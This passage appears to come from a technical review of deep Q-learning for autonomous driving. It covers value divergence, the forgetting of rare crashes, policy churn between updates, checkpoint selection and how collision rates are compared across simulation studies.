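Updates to state 2 pull w back down, but only slightly, because that state's target (1.98w) is almost equal to its estimate (2w). It takes more than 20 of them to undo one update to state 1. An agent that learns from states as it encounters them makes enough of these updates because it spends nearly all its time in state 2, but an agent that draws both states equally often from a buffer does not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses the same two states and discount, and describes the correct solution as "a repelling equilibrium" for such updates.

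A table would avoid this growth because it stores the two values separately. A target network would only delay it.

### How often this happens in practice

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues tested whether real DQNs behave like this by running 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They used the term "soft divergence" for estimates that went beyond that limit.

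No run diverged to infinity, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network, and in 33% of the runs with a variant that reduced overestimation but still took its target values from the network being trained. With double Q-learning and a target network, it occurred in about 10% of runs. Many estimates rose above a million and later returned to plausible levels.

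Less bootstrapping also reduced soft divergence. A multi-step target adds up several observed rewards before it uses an estimate. With plain Q-learning, moving from one-step to ten-step targets cut soft divergence from 94% of runs to 21%. Larger networks played better but, contrary to the team's expectation, made plain Q-learning less stable. Prioritised replay, which draws experiences with large errors more often, raised the rate of soft divergence for double Q-learning from 2% to 23%. This complicates its use in driving, where replaying crashes more often is an obvious way to make up for their rarity.

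Runs with impossible value estimates mostly scored worse, but some reached estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions in the right order.

Murphy notes that multi-step targets are strictly valid only if the current policy would choose the same intermediate actions. If a car brakes sensibly and then, by random exploration, pulls out in front of another vehicle, a multi-step target also lowers the estimated value of braking.

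The theory has improved considerably since 2018. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) proved that training with layer normalisation converges even on off-policy data, without a target network or a replay buffer, if the layer is wide enough and large weights are slightly penalised. Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of a network layer to a standard size, which limits the size of the Q-values. Training also converged on a well-known test problem built to make such methods diverge. Their simplified Q-learning agent matched the median Atari score of Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, in about a fiftieth of the training time. For linear value functions, *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that multi-step targets also counter the deadly triad if they cover enough steps.

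Runaway values are now largely preventable, and they are easy to notice because a value of a million is obviously wrong. But Gallici and colleagues point out that convergence does not guarantee correct values. A network can converge to plausible values that rank two manoeuvres in the wrong order.

### Why the errors matter most just before a crash

Suppose an agent crashes in one episode out of 250 and makes 40 decisions per episode. One stored experience in 10,000 is then a crash, and with batches of 64, only about one update in 156 includes a crash. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the general problem that most driving data comes from uneventful traffic and contains little information about safety, while informative events are so rare that estimates of how to adjust the network's weights vary widely and can mislead training.

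Crashes become rarer as the agent learns to drive better, and a DQN can then forget them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this in simple tasks. In the simplest, a player walks on a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it started always walking uphill and fell off again. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, its failure rate levelled off but never reached zero.

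A value network can forget that an action is fatal because its replay buffer discards the oldest experiences. Once the crashes are gone, no update keeps the values of the fatal actions low, and updates for safe states can raise them because all states share the same weights. A larger penalty does not prevent this, since the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the crash. Lipton and colleagues compare the problem to a car that must keep running people over now and then to remember that this is bad. The network forgets only while training continues, but a car with fixed weights may be using weights saved after the network had forgotten that some actions are fatal.

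Drawing stored crashes more often did not help in Lipton and colleagues' tests. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), where simulated agents had to avoid a predator, prioritised replay hardly changed their behaviour, but batches in which half the experiences were bad worked best. The studies differ in their tasks and in what they count as a bad experience, so they do not establish whether oversampling bad experiences helps in general. Oversampling can also distort the learned values when outcomes are uncertain. If pulling out in some state causes a crash one time in a hundred, but the batches show a crash half the time, the network learns a far too pessimistic value unless the training corrects for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that prioritised replay can concentrate on noise and outliers.

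Lipton and colleagues' solution was a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, drawn from buffers that keep the dangerous ones. Its prediction lowers the DQN's targets. The agents did far better on the two toy tasks with this addition. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game, the score rose but the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same.

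Avoiding crashes is also hard to learn because the right and wrong actions can have almost the same value until very late. In the invented junction, each decision carries a penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Suppose another car is approaching, there is still time to brake, and braking now is worth 9. If going for one more step and then braking is just as safe but delays the crossing by one decision, going is worth −0.1 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.81, which is 0.19 less than braking now.

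The action gap, the difference between the best and second-best values, is 0.19. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the network ranks the two actions wrongly about 45% of the time. A wrong ranking does no harm if the car brakes at the next step, as the value of 8.81 assumes. Half a second later, the two actions may have values of roughly 9 and −100. At 50 km/h, the car travels only 7 metres in that time, and the network has to represent a drop of more than 100 points over that distance with very few crashes to learn from. If it smooths out the drop, it can still assign a high value to going when going would already lead to a crash.

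Lipton and colleagues saw a related effect in the cart-pole task. When their second network gave a warning only in the last five moves before the pole fell, the warning came too late for the DQN to recover. In the more successful runs, the second network often predicted a moderate risk, between 0.1 and 0.5, which they suspect gave the DQN a more useful signal.

The training loss does not reveal such errors. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 5 in one state out of 10,000, and this is enough to reverse a decision. The error adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error, while a harmless error of 0.1 in every state adds 0.01. A low loss also shows only that the estimates are close to their targets, which are themselves computed largely from other estimates. The average return can hide these errors too, as the following comparison shows.

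### Four methods at one junction

Xie and Liu compared DQN with three other methods at their simulated five-vehicle junction. They used four layouts, in which one, two, three or four of the other vehicles cross the agent's path. The reward at each step is

r = −6 · ((v − 5) / 5)² − 100 · Σ 1 / (d² + 0.01)

where v is the car's speed in metres per second, d is its distance in metres to another vehicle, and the sum runs over all four of them. Standing still costs 6 points per decision. Another vehicle costs 4 points at a distance of 5 metres, 99 at 1 metre and 385 at half a metre. There is no separate penalty for a collision.

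For comparison, Xie and Liu computed a near-optimal solution with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly recombines and improves a population of candidate action sequences. The search used the exact future motion of the traffic and took about six minutes per starting state, whereas the trained DQN takes 0.05 milliseconds per decision. The highest-reward solutions the search found avoided collisions from all 4,500 starting states, so a safe way through always existed. This suggests that the learned policies crashed because of errors in learning, not because the reward favoured crashing.

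The four methods obtain their training targets in different ways:

- Fitted value iteration (FVI) learns the value of each state. It uses a model of the traffic to try all nine accelerations for one step, and adds the network's estimate for the state that follows. It needs the model while driving, too.
- DQN learns from the one action it actually took, plus its estimate of the best next action.
- Rollout classification policy iteration (RCPI) has no value network. From each training state it simulates all nine accelerations, follows the current policy to the end of each run, and adds up the rewards. It then trains a policy network to pick the action with the highest total.
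- D-DDPG is an actor-critic method, adapted from one for continuous actions. Its critic learns by bootstrapping.

Xie and Liu trained each method with five seeds. They kept the checkpoint with the highest average return from each run and tested it from 4,000 new starting states, for a total of 20,000 test runs per method.

| Method | Collisions in 20,000 runs | Return lost against the reference | Drop after the best checkpoint | Simulated steps used in targets |
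|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI | 1 | 0.55 | 0.4% | 37.9 billion |
| FVI | 20 | 20.98 | 35.6% | 1.44 billion |
| D-DDPG | 26 | 9.92 | 94.6% | 160 million |
| DQN | 79 | 18.40 | 10.5% | 160 million |

The drop is the best checkpoint's return minus the average return of the last ten checkpoints, divided by the absolute value of the reference return.

DQN's collision rate was zero with one crossing vehicle, 0.16% with two, 0.36% with three and 1.06% with four. Its average return was slightly better than FVI's, yet it collided four times as often. D-DDPG lost less than half as much return as FVI but had slightly more collisions, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Collisions were so rare that they hardly affected the average returns.

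It is not entirely clear why FVI collided less than DQN, since both methods bootstrap and take a maximum over actions. One likely reason is that FVI uses a model to predict the immediate result of all nine actions, including those that lead to a collision, both in training and at every driving decision. DQN learns only from the results of actions it has tried.

RCPI has an advantage because the simulated traffic contains no randomness, so one rollout gives the exact return of an action under the current policy. The training target contains no estimates, so a wrong value cannot carry an error from one update to the next. The policy network may still fail to reproduce the best action in some states, which probably explains the single collision.

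RCPI needed far more simulated data than DQN. It used an average of 237 simulated steps for each training target, while DQN used one. At a quarter of a second per step, RCPI's 37.9 billion steps amount to 300 years of driving. DQN reused its experiences many times, and its 2.5 million actions amount to about a week. The comparison gives both methods the same number of network updates but different amounts of experience, so it does not show how well DQN would do with more experience. RCPI's targets are also exact only because the model is exact. If other drivers reacted unpredictably, RCPI would have to average many rollouts per action, and any mistake in the model would affect every rollout.

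None of the collision rates applies to real roads. The simulated traffic moves at constant speed, whereas real drivers may make room for another car or act unexpectedly. The simulator also treats vehicles as points and counts a collision only when two come within 0.5 metres of each other. Two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, crossing at right angles, touch when their centres are about 3 metres apart in both directions, so some runs without a recorded collision could have been crashes between real cars. At the target speed of 5 metres per second, a car moves 1.25 metres per step, so two vehicles could pass through each other undetected if the simulator checks distances only once per step.

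Xie and Liu recommend DQN, despite its collisions, when no reliable traffic model is available and training must be stable. DQN's return fell far less after its best checkpoint than D-DDPG's did. They suggest that D-DDPG's two networks can reinforce each other's errors, because the actor moves towards an action that the critic overrates and the critic then trains on that action. They advise against D-DDPG for cars that continue learning after deployment, because the policy may suddenly get worse. They also recommend a separate safety check whichever method a car uses, because none of the four avoided every collision.

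The figure of 10.5% is limited evidence that DQN is stable, because DQN reached its best checkpoint about 96% of the way through training and had little time left to decline. D-DDPG peaked about a third of the way through. DQN was still improving slowly at the end, so longer training might have reduced its collisions or revealed a later decline. Xie and Liu also tested plain DQN, without double Q-learning or multi-step targets, so its 79 collisions do not show how much those corrections would help at a junction.

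## Choosing which trained policy to keep

Training a DQN produces a new network after every update, and an engineer has to pick one of them to drive the car. Two of these networks can earn almost the same average return and still act differently when a collision is near. The word "instability" covers several such differences:

- **Change during training.** A few updates later, the same network prefers a different action in the same state. One checkpoint waits for a crossing car and the next pulls out in front of it.
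- **Differences between seeds.** Two training runs share the same code and reward but differ in their random choices. One produces a car that overtakes early, the other a car that stays behind the lorry.
- **Sensitivity of a frozen policy.** The weights no longer change, but the network picks different actions in nearly identical states. The car wavers between "stop" and "go", or starts to overtake and then pulls back in.

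A frozen policy's sensitivity is the only kind of instability that can appear within a single journey. Changes during training and differences between random seeds determine which policy the car gets.

### How fast the greedy policy changes

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much of the policy a single update changes. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, they define the change in a state s as

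W(s) = ½ · Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

where the sum runs over all actions. For greedy policies, W is 1 if the highest-valued action has changed and 0 if it hasn't, so its average over many states is the fraction of states with a new greedy action. They took the states from the replay buffer and compared the network with its target network at moments when the target network was exactly one update old.

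On 15 Atari games, one update of Double DQN changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. For R2D2, a larger agent with a different network, optimiser and replay method, it was about 6%. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. The measurements put it at about one. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

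Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions. This happened even in *Pong*, where the policy was arguably already optimal, so most of these changes cannot be improvements. They barely lower the score because many different policies can earn the same return. For example, a car on an empty motorway loses nothing by changing lanes two seconds later.

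An average over all states is therefore a poor guide to safety. A churn of 5% could consist entirely of harmless lane choices or include the few states in which pulling out causes a crash.

Schaul and colleagues also looked for the cause of churn. It stayed high when they held the training data fixed, and also when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns. It fell sharply when they froze the deep layers and trained only a linear function. They conclude that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a network that shares its weights across all states. Deeper networks churned more, so the small networks common in driving research may churn less than the ones they tested. They measured churn in games and toy tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to traffic.

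### When a small error flips the choice

Suppose a car is approaching a junction, and its network assigns a value of 8.3 to stopping and 8.5 to going. The car goes, because going has the higher value, with an action gap of 0.2. The next training batch contains only motorway driving, but the update changes shared weights and happens to raise the value of stopping to 8.45 and lower the value of going to 8.40. The car now stops, although the agent has learned nothing new about junctions.

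If each update moved the values of both actions by independent, normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.15, it would reverse a gap of 0.2 about 17% of the time and a gap of 1 about once in 800,000 updates. Schaul and colleagues tested the link between gap size and churn with advantage learning, a variant of Q-learning that artificially lowers the values of inferior actions. The gaps grew and churn fell substantially.

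The harm from a flip depends on the true values. If stopping is worth 8.3 and going is worth 8.5, the wrong choice lowers the expected return by 0.2. But if the network has not learned the steep drop in value just before a collision, the true value of going may be −90. The network still estimates the two actions as nearly equal, so whether a given checkpoint crashes there is partly chance.

### Churn that feeds on itself

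Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, studied how the side effects of updates build up during training. An update for one batch of states also changes the Q-values of states outside the batch, and in some of those states the greedy action changes too. These changes then affect the targets of later updates, which move the weights again. In their Double DQN runs, both the drift in values and the share of changed greedy actions grew as updates accumulated.

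Their remedy draws a second batch at each update and adds a penalty to the loss,

λ · (Q_new(s, a) − Q_old(s, a))²

averaged over that second batch, where Q_old is the network from one update earlier. This discourages changes in states that the update was not about. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, Double DQN learned faster and reached higher scores with the penalty.

Switching to a policy-gradient method does not remove the problem. Tang and Berseth point out that PPO limits policy changes only for states in the current batch, so the policy can change more in other states. They also measured clear churn in PPO.

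Some churn may be worth keeping because it helps the agent explore. Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN almost without random actions, and in many games it learned about as well as before. When they also let the older target network choose the actions, which removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. However, a separate acting network kept most of the benefit even when they refreshed it only about every 1,000 updates. Exploration therefore needs far less churn than DQN produces, which fits Tang and Berseth's finding that reducing churn can improve learning.

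This kind of exploration mostly tries actions whose estimated values are already close to the highest. That is useful when some actions are deadly, since the agent seldom tries them and episodes last longer. For the same reason, it probably does little to keep the network's value estimates for deadly actions accurate.

### Losing sight of danger while the score improves

Lipton and colleagues saw DQNs forget dangers in toy tasks. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of similar forgetting in a driving simulator. They trained five DQNs in Highway-env for 50,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 episodes, and examined each checkpoint's Q-values in four hand-made scenes where other vehicles hemmed the car in. They measured "criticality" as the variance of the Q-values across the five actions, which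 is high when some actions have much lower Q-values than others.

Criticality rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four scenes, sharply in two of them, while the average reward kept rising. Criticality began to fall as the agents stopped taking many random actions.

Five other DQNs used a different exploration schedule, which reduced random actions only when the average reward beat its previous best. These agents kept or increased their criticality in three scenes and lost it in one after episode 1,500. Both groups ended with similar rewards, so an engineer could not have told them apart by reward alone.

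A fall in this variance is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the policy has become dangerous. A better policy can recover from more mistakes, so a single wrong action lowers the expected return less, and the variance falls. The team also cautions that high variance may reflect uncertainty instead of danger. The variance does not measure the action gap either. Q-values of 9, 8.9 and −50 have a large variance, but the gap between the best two actions is only 0.1.

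Lipton and colleagues' remedy for forgetting, which they call intrinsic fear, changes the DQN's target to

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here F is the catastrophe probability estimated by the second network, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The second network learns to classify the last k states before each catastrophe as dangerous, so the designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. The penalty starts at zero and grows to its full size because this made training with larger penalties more stable.

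Lipton and colleagues set k to 5 moves on the hill and 20 for the pole on the cart. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 3.5 seconds to stop, or 7 decisions at two per second. At 100 km/h it needs 14. If k is smaller than the number of decisions needed to stop, the warning can come when the crash is already unavoidable, but a much larger k counts ordinary driving as dangerous too.

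The drawback is that the policy may avoid useful states merely because they resemble the run-up to a crash. Lipton and colleagues proved that the average reward per step falls by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, F is accurate and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. For ε = 1%, this bound is 0.005 with λ = 0.5, as in their Atari tests. For the same ε, it is 0.4 with λ = 40, as on the hill, which is a large part of the maximum reward of 1.

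The assumption that ε is small is harder to justify for driving, because a car merging into dense traffic has to spend time close to other vehicles even if it drives perfectly. The theorem also limits only the lost reward and does not guarantee fewer crashes. Intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced catastrophes in *Asteroids*, but it did not make catastrophes rarer in *Seaquest*. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the *Seaquest* agent may have accepted catastrophes in exchange for reward.

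If a manufacturer keeps training the same network on new traffic situations, the network can also gradually lose its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in DQN and Rainbow when the tasks kept changing. Eventually only a tiny fraction of the network's units were active. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn grows as plasticity declines, because updates for different states increasingly push the weights in related directions. Penalizing churn improved learning in most of their 24 test environments, none of which involved driving. The latest checkpoint is therefore not always the best one to continue training from.

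### Same code, different drivers

Repeating a training run with another seed can produce a policy that drives differently, even if the average return is the same. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) compared ten seeds on each of 18 simulated robot-control tasks. The baseline algorithms achieved high returns, but their policies differed greatly between runs. In one task, the same running robot learned to start with a small hop in one run, a walk in another and a medium-sized hop in a third. Hussing and colleagues warn that such differences make safety validation unreliable, since an apparent improvement after a change to the reward may be due to the seed.

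*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the greedy rule. Suppose a task has H decisions in a row, each between two actions so similar in value that no realistic amount of data could separate them. Estimation errors then determine every choice, and repeated runs can return up to 2^H different policies, which is 1,024 for ten decisions.

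Zhang and colleagues replace the greedy rule with one that goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose value is within a set tolerance of the best. Small errors in the values then change the choice only when the gap between an action's value and the best value is close to the tolerance. Drawing the tolerance at random makes this unlikely. For problems with a limited number of states, they proved that this rule keeps the list of possible policies short. In tests on standard control tasks, including a DQN balancing a pole over 25 runs, larger tolerances gave more stable but worse results.

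The rule can leave a car stuck at a junction. Suppose the order is stop, hold, go and the tolerance is 0.5. The road is clear, and going now has a value of 9. As before, a delay of one decision lowers this to 8.81, which is within the tolerance, so the agent stops. Half a second later it faces the same choice and stops again, so the car never leaves, even though each delay lowers the value by only 0.19.

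Hussing and colleagues instead make the policy more random where the Q-values are unreliable. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so a larger α makes the probabilities more equal. α grows with the disagreement between two value networks trained together. This cut the differences between runs about a hundredfold. With the strongest setting, the return fell by roughly 5% for the more stable of two base algorithms and by over 10% for the other.

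Policies from different runs can be similar even when each one is indecisive. Suppose one run assigns a value of 5.1 to stopping and 4.9 to going, and another assigns the reverse. The greedy policies do opposite things. At α = 1, the first policy goes 45% of the time and the second 55%, so the two are similar, but each car stops or goes at the junction with nearly equal probability. The method was built for continuous robot movements, where a little randomness does less damage.

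Training runs with different seeds can also differ in safety alone. When Lipton and colleagues first tried a short warning distance in the cart-pole task, some runs survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes.

### A frozen policy that wavers

Churn stops once training ends and the weights are fixed. The same input then always produces the same Q-values, so a greedy policy always picks the same action. But the input keeps changing, because sensor readings vary and the state changes as the car moves.

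Suppose the network makes the car go if it would clear the junction more than 1.5 seconds before a crossing car arrives, and stop otherwise. The true margin is 1.6 seconds, but the measured margin has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. The measured margin is below 1.5 seconds about 31% of the time, and the network then chooses to stop. If the errors are independent, two successive decisions at this true margin differ about 43% of the time.

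Neither braking nor accelerating need be dangerous on its own. But a car that brakes takes longer to clear the junction, and if it then accelerates again, it has a smaller margin than it had at first. Unless training included sensor errors, the Q-value for going is based on the car continuing to follow its policy with accurate readings. The same problem arises when a car abandons an overtaking manoeuvre, because it loses speed and time in the other lane and must then find a gap to return to.

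An agent's performance can depend heavily on a few states. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which attacks on critical states alone, about 1% of the total, reduced an agent's performance by 40%. Unlike random sensor noise, an attacker picks the worst moment, so this result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary driving.

Designers have several ways to suppress wavering. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* lets its agent decide on lane changes only every two seconds and deducts 1 point for each change, so pulling out and back in loses 2 points. By comparison, driving at the top of the permitted speed range earns 1 point per decision. The 2017 junction agent cannot waver once it has set off, because it cannot take back a decision to go. Designers can also have the agent keep its previous action unless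 a new one's estimated value is higher by a set margin.

Each of these also makes it harder to abandon a manoeuvre that has become dangerous. With a two-second interval, a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres before the policy can choose a new action. Exempting emergency braking from a margin makes the margin work better, but the policy can then switch back and forth again when braking and continuing have similar values.

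### Picking a checkpoint without fooling oneself

Many researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest average return, as Xie and Liu did. This guards against a late decline such as the one they saw in their actor-critic, but it barely takes collisions into account. With the rewards from the invented junction, a checkpoint that clears the junction on its fifth decision and crashes in 1% of episodes has a slightly higher average return than one that clears it on its tenth and crashes in 0.2%, because saving two and a half seconds outweighs crashing five times as often.

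A safer procedure puts collisions first, as Schmidt and colleagues did when they selected SafeDQN policies by crash rate:

1. Train several seeds and save checkpoints from each at regular intervals.
2. Run every checkpoint through the same selection episodes. Record collisions, near misses and return, along with its choices in a fixed set of dangerous scenes.
3. Discard checkpoints that exceed a safety limit set in advance, and rank the rest by return.
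4. Test the chosen checkpoint on new episodes that played no part in training or selection.
5. Report the results for every seed, including failed runs.

The new episodes are necessary because choosing the best of many results favours lucky ones. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true collision rate of 1%, and each drives 100 selection episodes. Each has a 37% chance of finishing without a crash. The chance that at least one does is 99.99%, so the engineer will almost certainly pick a checkpoint that appears never to crash.

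Longer tests reduce the effect but do not remove it. If each of the 20 policies is tested on 1,000 episodes, the best has 4.6 collisions on average, an apparent rate of 0.46%. Its expected rate on new episodes is still 1%.

Selection is still worthwhile when the checkpoints' true crash rates differ. Suppose ten of the 20 checkpoints crash in 0.5% of episodes and ten in 2%. An engineer who picks at random among those with no crash in 100 episodes will pick one of the worse ten about one time in six. With 1,000 episodes each, checkpoints in the better group average 5 crashes and those in the worse group average 20, so the engineer would rarely confuse them.

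The final test stays unbiased only if its result does not influence the choice of policy. An engineer who sees a poor result, picks another checkpoint and reruns the same episodes is using the test set as a second selection set. Updating the weights after the test causes a similar problem, because the car then has an untested policy. At the churn rates measured on Atari, even one further update could change the policy's action in several percent of states.

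Averages over seeds can hide a bad network. Xie and Liu's 79 DQN collisions are a total for five trained networks, each tested in 4,000 runs. The average would be the same whether each network caused about 16 collisions or one network caused all 79 and so crashed in 2% of its runs. Results for all seeds show how reliable a training method is, but a car's safety depends on the one network it uses.

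## Measuring how often the agent collides

The table below compares seven studies that report how often a value-based driving agent collided or failed, with rates from 0.1% to 91%. *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest rate, one failure in 1,000 episodes, for an agent that followed a single car in CARLA. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues) reports the highest, for a plain DQN that drove on a two-lane road in the same simulator and completed only 8.6% of its episodes without a collision. The second agent had a much harder task, so these figures do not show that the first is the better driver.

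The table also includes Xie and Liu's junction study and four others. *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (Tram, Jansson and colleagues) compared an ordinary DQN with a recurrent one, which has a memory of earlier observations. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (Cao and Yun, 2022) compared DQN with PPO and A2C, another actor-critic method. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained DQNs for motorway driving as a baseline for agents guided by language models. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) used Rainbow to train one policy shared by many cars in a road network.

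All the rates come from simulation, and none of these agents had a separate safety layer.

| Study and agent | Task and simulator | Other traffic | Test episodes | Training seeds | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram and colleagues, DQN | Junctions, own simulator | 1–4 cars; some yield, some do not | 300 per evaluation | Not stated | Collision | 1.75% |
| Same, recurrent DQN | Same | Same | Same | Not stated | Collision | 0.85% |
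| Anvar and colleagues, DQN | Motorway; merging (Highway-env) | Scripted | 100 per task | 1 | Collision | 11%; 27% |
| Cao and Yun, DQN | Left turn; roundabout (Highway-env) | Brakes according to right of way | 10,000 per task | 5 | Collision | 56.9%; 14.7% |
| Fan, Rainbow | 14 junctions, SUMO | Human-driver model and other agents | 100 runs of 1,000 s per setting | Not stated | Vehicles in a collision, per vehicle | 0.59–3.39% |
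| Hafidi and colleagues, double duelling DQN | Braking behind one car, CARLA | Fixed speed profiles | 1,000 | Not stated | Episode ends before 30 s | 0.1% |
| Yan and colleagues, DQN | Two-lane road; merging; exiting (CARLA) | Random mix of driving styles | 100 per condition (two-lane); 1,000 (others) | Not stated | Collision | 91.4%; 2.7%; 37.9% |
| Xie and Liu, DQN | Five-vehicle junction, own simulator | Constant speed | 20,000 | 5 | Distance under 0.5 m | 0.4% |

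### Why the rates differ

Differences in task difficulty explain much of the range in collision rates. The braking agent chose only between four brake pressures, coasting and full acceleration, and the single car ahead of it kept to a fixed speed profile. No other vehicle could cut in, which Hafidi and colleagues name as a limitation. They also cite an earlier braking study with a collision rate of 0% when the time to collision was above 1.5 seconds, a condition that leaves out the hardest cases.

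Cao and Yun's agent had to turn left at a junction where the crossing traffic had right of way. With each of the three methods, it collided in more than half of the test episodes. The reward also penalized collisions lightly. The agent lost 5 points for a collision and earned 1 point for driving at top speed, apparently at every decision.

Yan and colleagues used the same plain DQN method for several tasks, with a somewhat different reward for each. Its collision rate ranged from 2.7% when merging to 91.4% on the two-lane road. On the two-lane road, the agent could drive at 10 metres per second while the surrounding cars started at 5 to 6, so an agent rewarded for speed kept catching up with them.

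The collision rate also depends on how the other cars behave. Yan and colleagues ran the same tasks with drivers who sometimes forced their way into another lane. Each driver did this at most once per episode, with a probability of at most one in nine. The DQN's collision rate when merging rose from 2.7% to 38%. Tram and colleagues mixed drivers who always gave way, drivers who slowed down without stopping, and drivers who did not yield. A driver who yields can prevent a collision that the agent would otherwise have caused, but the cars that ignored the lorry in Hoel and colleagues' experiments never yielded.

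Traffic density can have a large effect too. In Fan's network, when the agents controlled 12 of the 14 junctions and 80% of the cars, 0.595% of vehicles were in a collision. With a quarter fewer cars, the share fell to 0.156%. But when the agents controlled 10 junctions, the share rose slightly with the same reduction in cars, from 0.593% to 0.664%. Fan trained the policy separately for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to how well each training run went.

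The collision rate also depends on what the agent can perceive. A single observation of a car's position, speed and acceleration often does not show whether its driver intends to yield, but a few observations in a row may. This is probably why the recurrent DQN collided about half as often as the ordinary one. In Cao and Yun's study, a network with an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each nearby vehicle, cut DQN's collision rate for the left turn from 56.9% to 14.6% with the same task and reward.

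Anvar and colleagues gave their agent only four numbers: its speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. They suspect merging was difficult because the agent had no information about turn signals or the other cars' positions within their lanes.

Nearly all of these agents received exact data from the simulator, as is usual in this research. Hafidi and colleagues' agent used a simulated radar and still had the lowest failure rate, which again suggests that following one car was easy.

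Anvar and colleagues' DQN also collided less often when they trained it for 50,000 steps instead of 20,000. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 63% to 89% on the motorway and from 62% to 73% for merging. On the motorway, the average speed fell from 28.3 to 26.8 metres per second and the agent changed lanes half as often, so part of the gain came from more cautious driving. They ran each training length only once, both times with seed 42, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement another seed would reproduce.

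Slow driving has an extra advantage in this simulator because faster cars pull away and leave the slow car on an emptier road. In a faster-running version of the motorway task, a language model choosing the actions collided in 6% of episodes, compared with 21% for the better DQN. But it drove at about 20.5 metres per second, close to the lowest speed on the scale, and never changed lanes.

Finally, a longer episode gives the agent more time to crash. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of colliding in every 10 seconds of driving. Its collision rate is 1.3% in 13-second episodes, the limit in Cao and Yun's tests, and 3.9% in 40-second episodes, the limit in Yan and colleagues' tests. In a 1,000-second run like Fan's, it would almost certainly be above 60%.

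### Timeouts and denominators

Whether a low collision rate is a good result depends on how often the agent completed the task, because an agent that stays parked can't drive into anyone.

Tram and colleagues' DQN succeeded in 87.5% of episodes, collided in 1.75% and timed out in the remaining 10.75%. The recurrent DQN succeeded in 98%. The ordinary DQN therefore failed about six times as often as the recurrent one but collided only twice as often. The reward did little to discourage timeouts, since the penalty was 0.1 points for a timeout and 2 for a collision.

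Cao and Yun report timeouts separately as a "freezing rate", and excluding them changes how the methods compare. At the roundabout, DQN collided in 14.7% of all episodes and PPO in 20.5%, but DQN froze in 51.3% and PPO in only 5.1%. Among episodes that ended in a successful crossing or a collision, DQN collided in 30% and PPO in 22%. The same reversal occurs for the left turn, where DQN had the lowest collision rate of the three methods over all episodes but the highest when frozen episodes are excluded.

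The freezing rate also has problems. Other cars sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the road, so the agent had to wait. The time limit was also tight. At the roundabout, the car had to cover more than 135 metres in 13 seconds, an average speed of over 37 km/h, so a cautious human driver could also have been counted as frozen.

Yan and colleagues' ramp results show why a report needs both the collision-free rate and the success rate. Their plain DQN avoided collisions in 97.3% of merging episodes but merged successfully in only 59.3%. On the exit task, it avoided collisions in 62.1% of episodes but never reached the exit. When other drivers forced lane changes, the merging agent had a success rate of 73.7% and a collision-free rate of 62.0%, so some episodes must have counted as successes despite a collision.

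Some studies count timeouts as collisions. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) defines the collision rate as 100% minus the success rate, and an episode succeeds only if all vehicles cross within 50 steps. By that definition, the collision rate would be 12.5% for Tram and colleagues' DQN and 66% for Cao and Yun's DQN at the roundabout.

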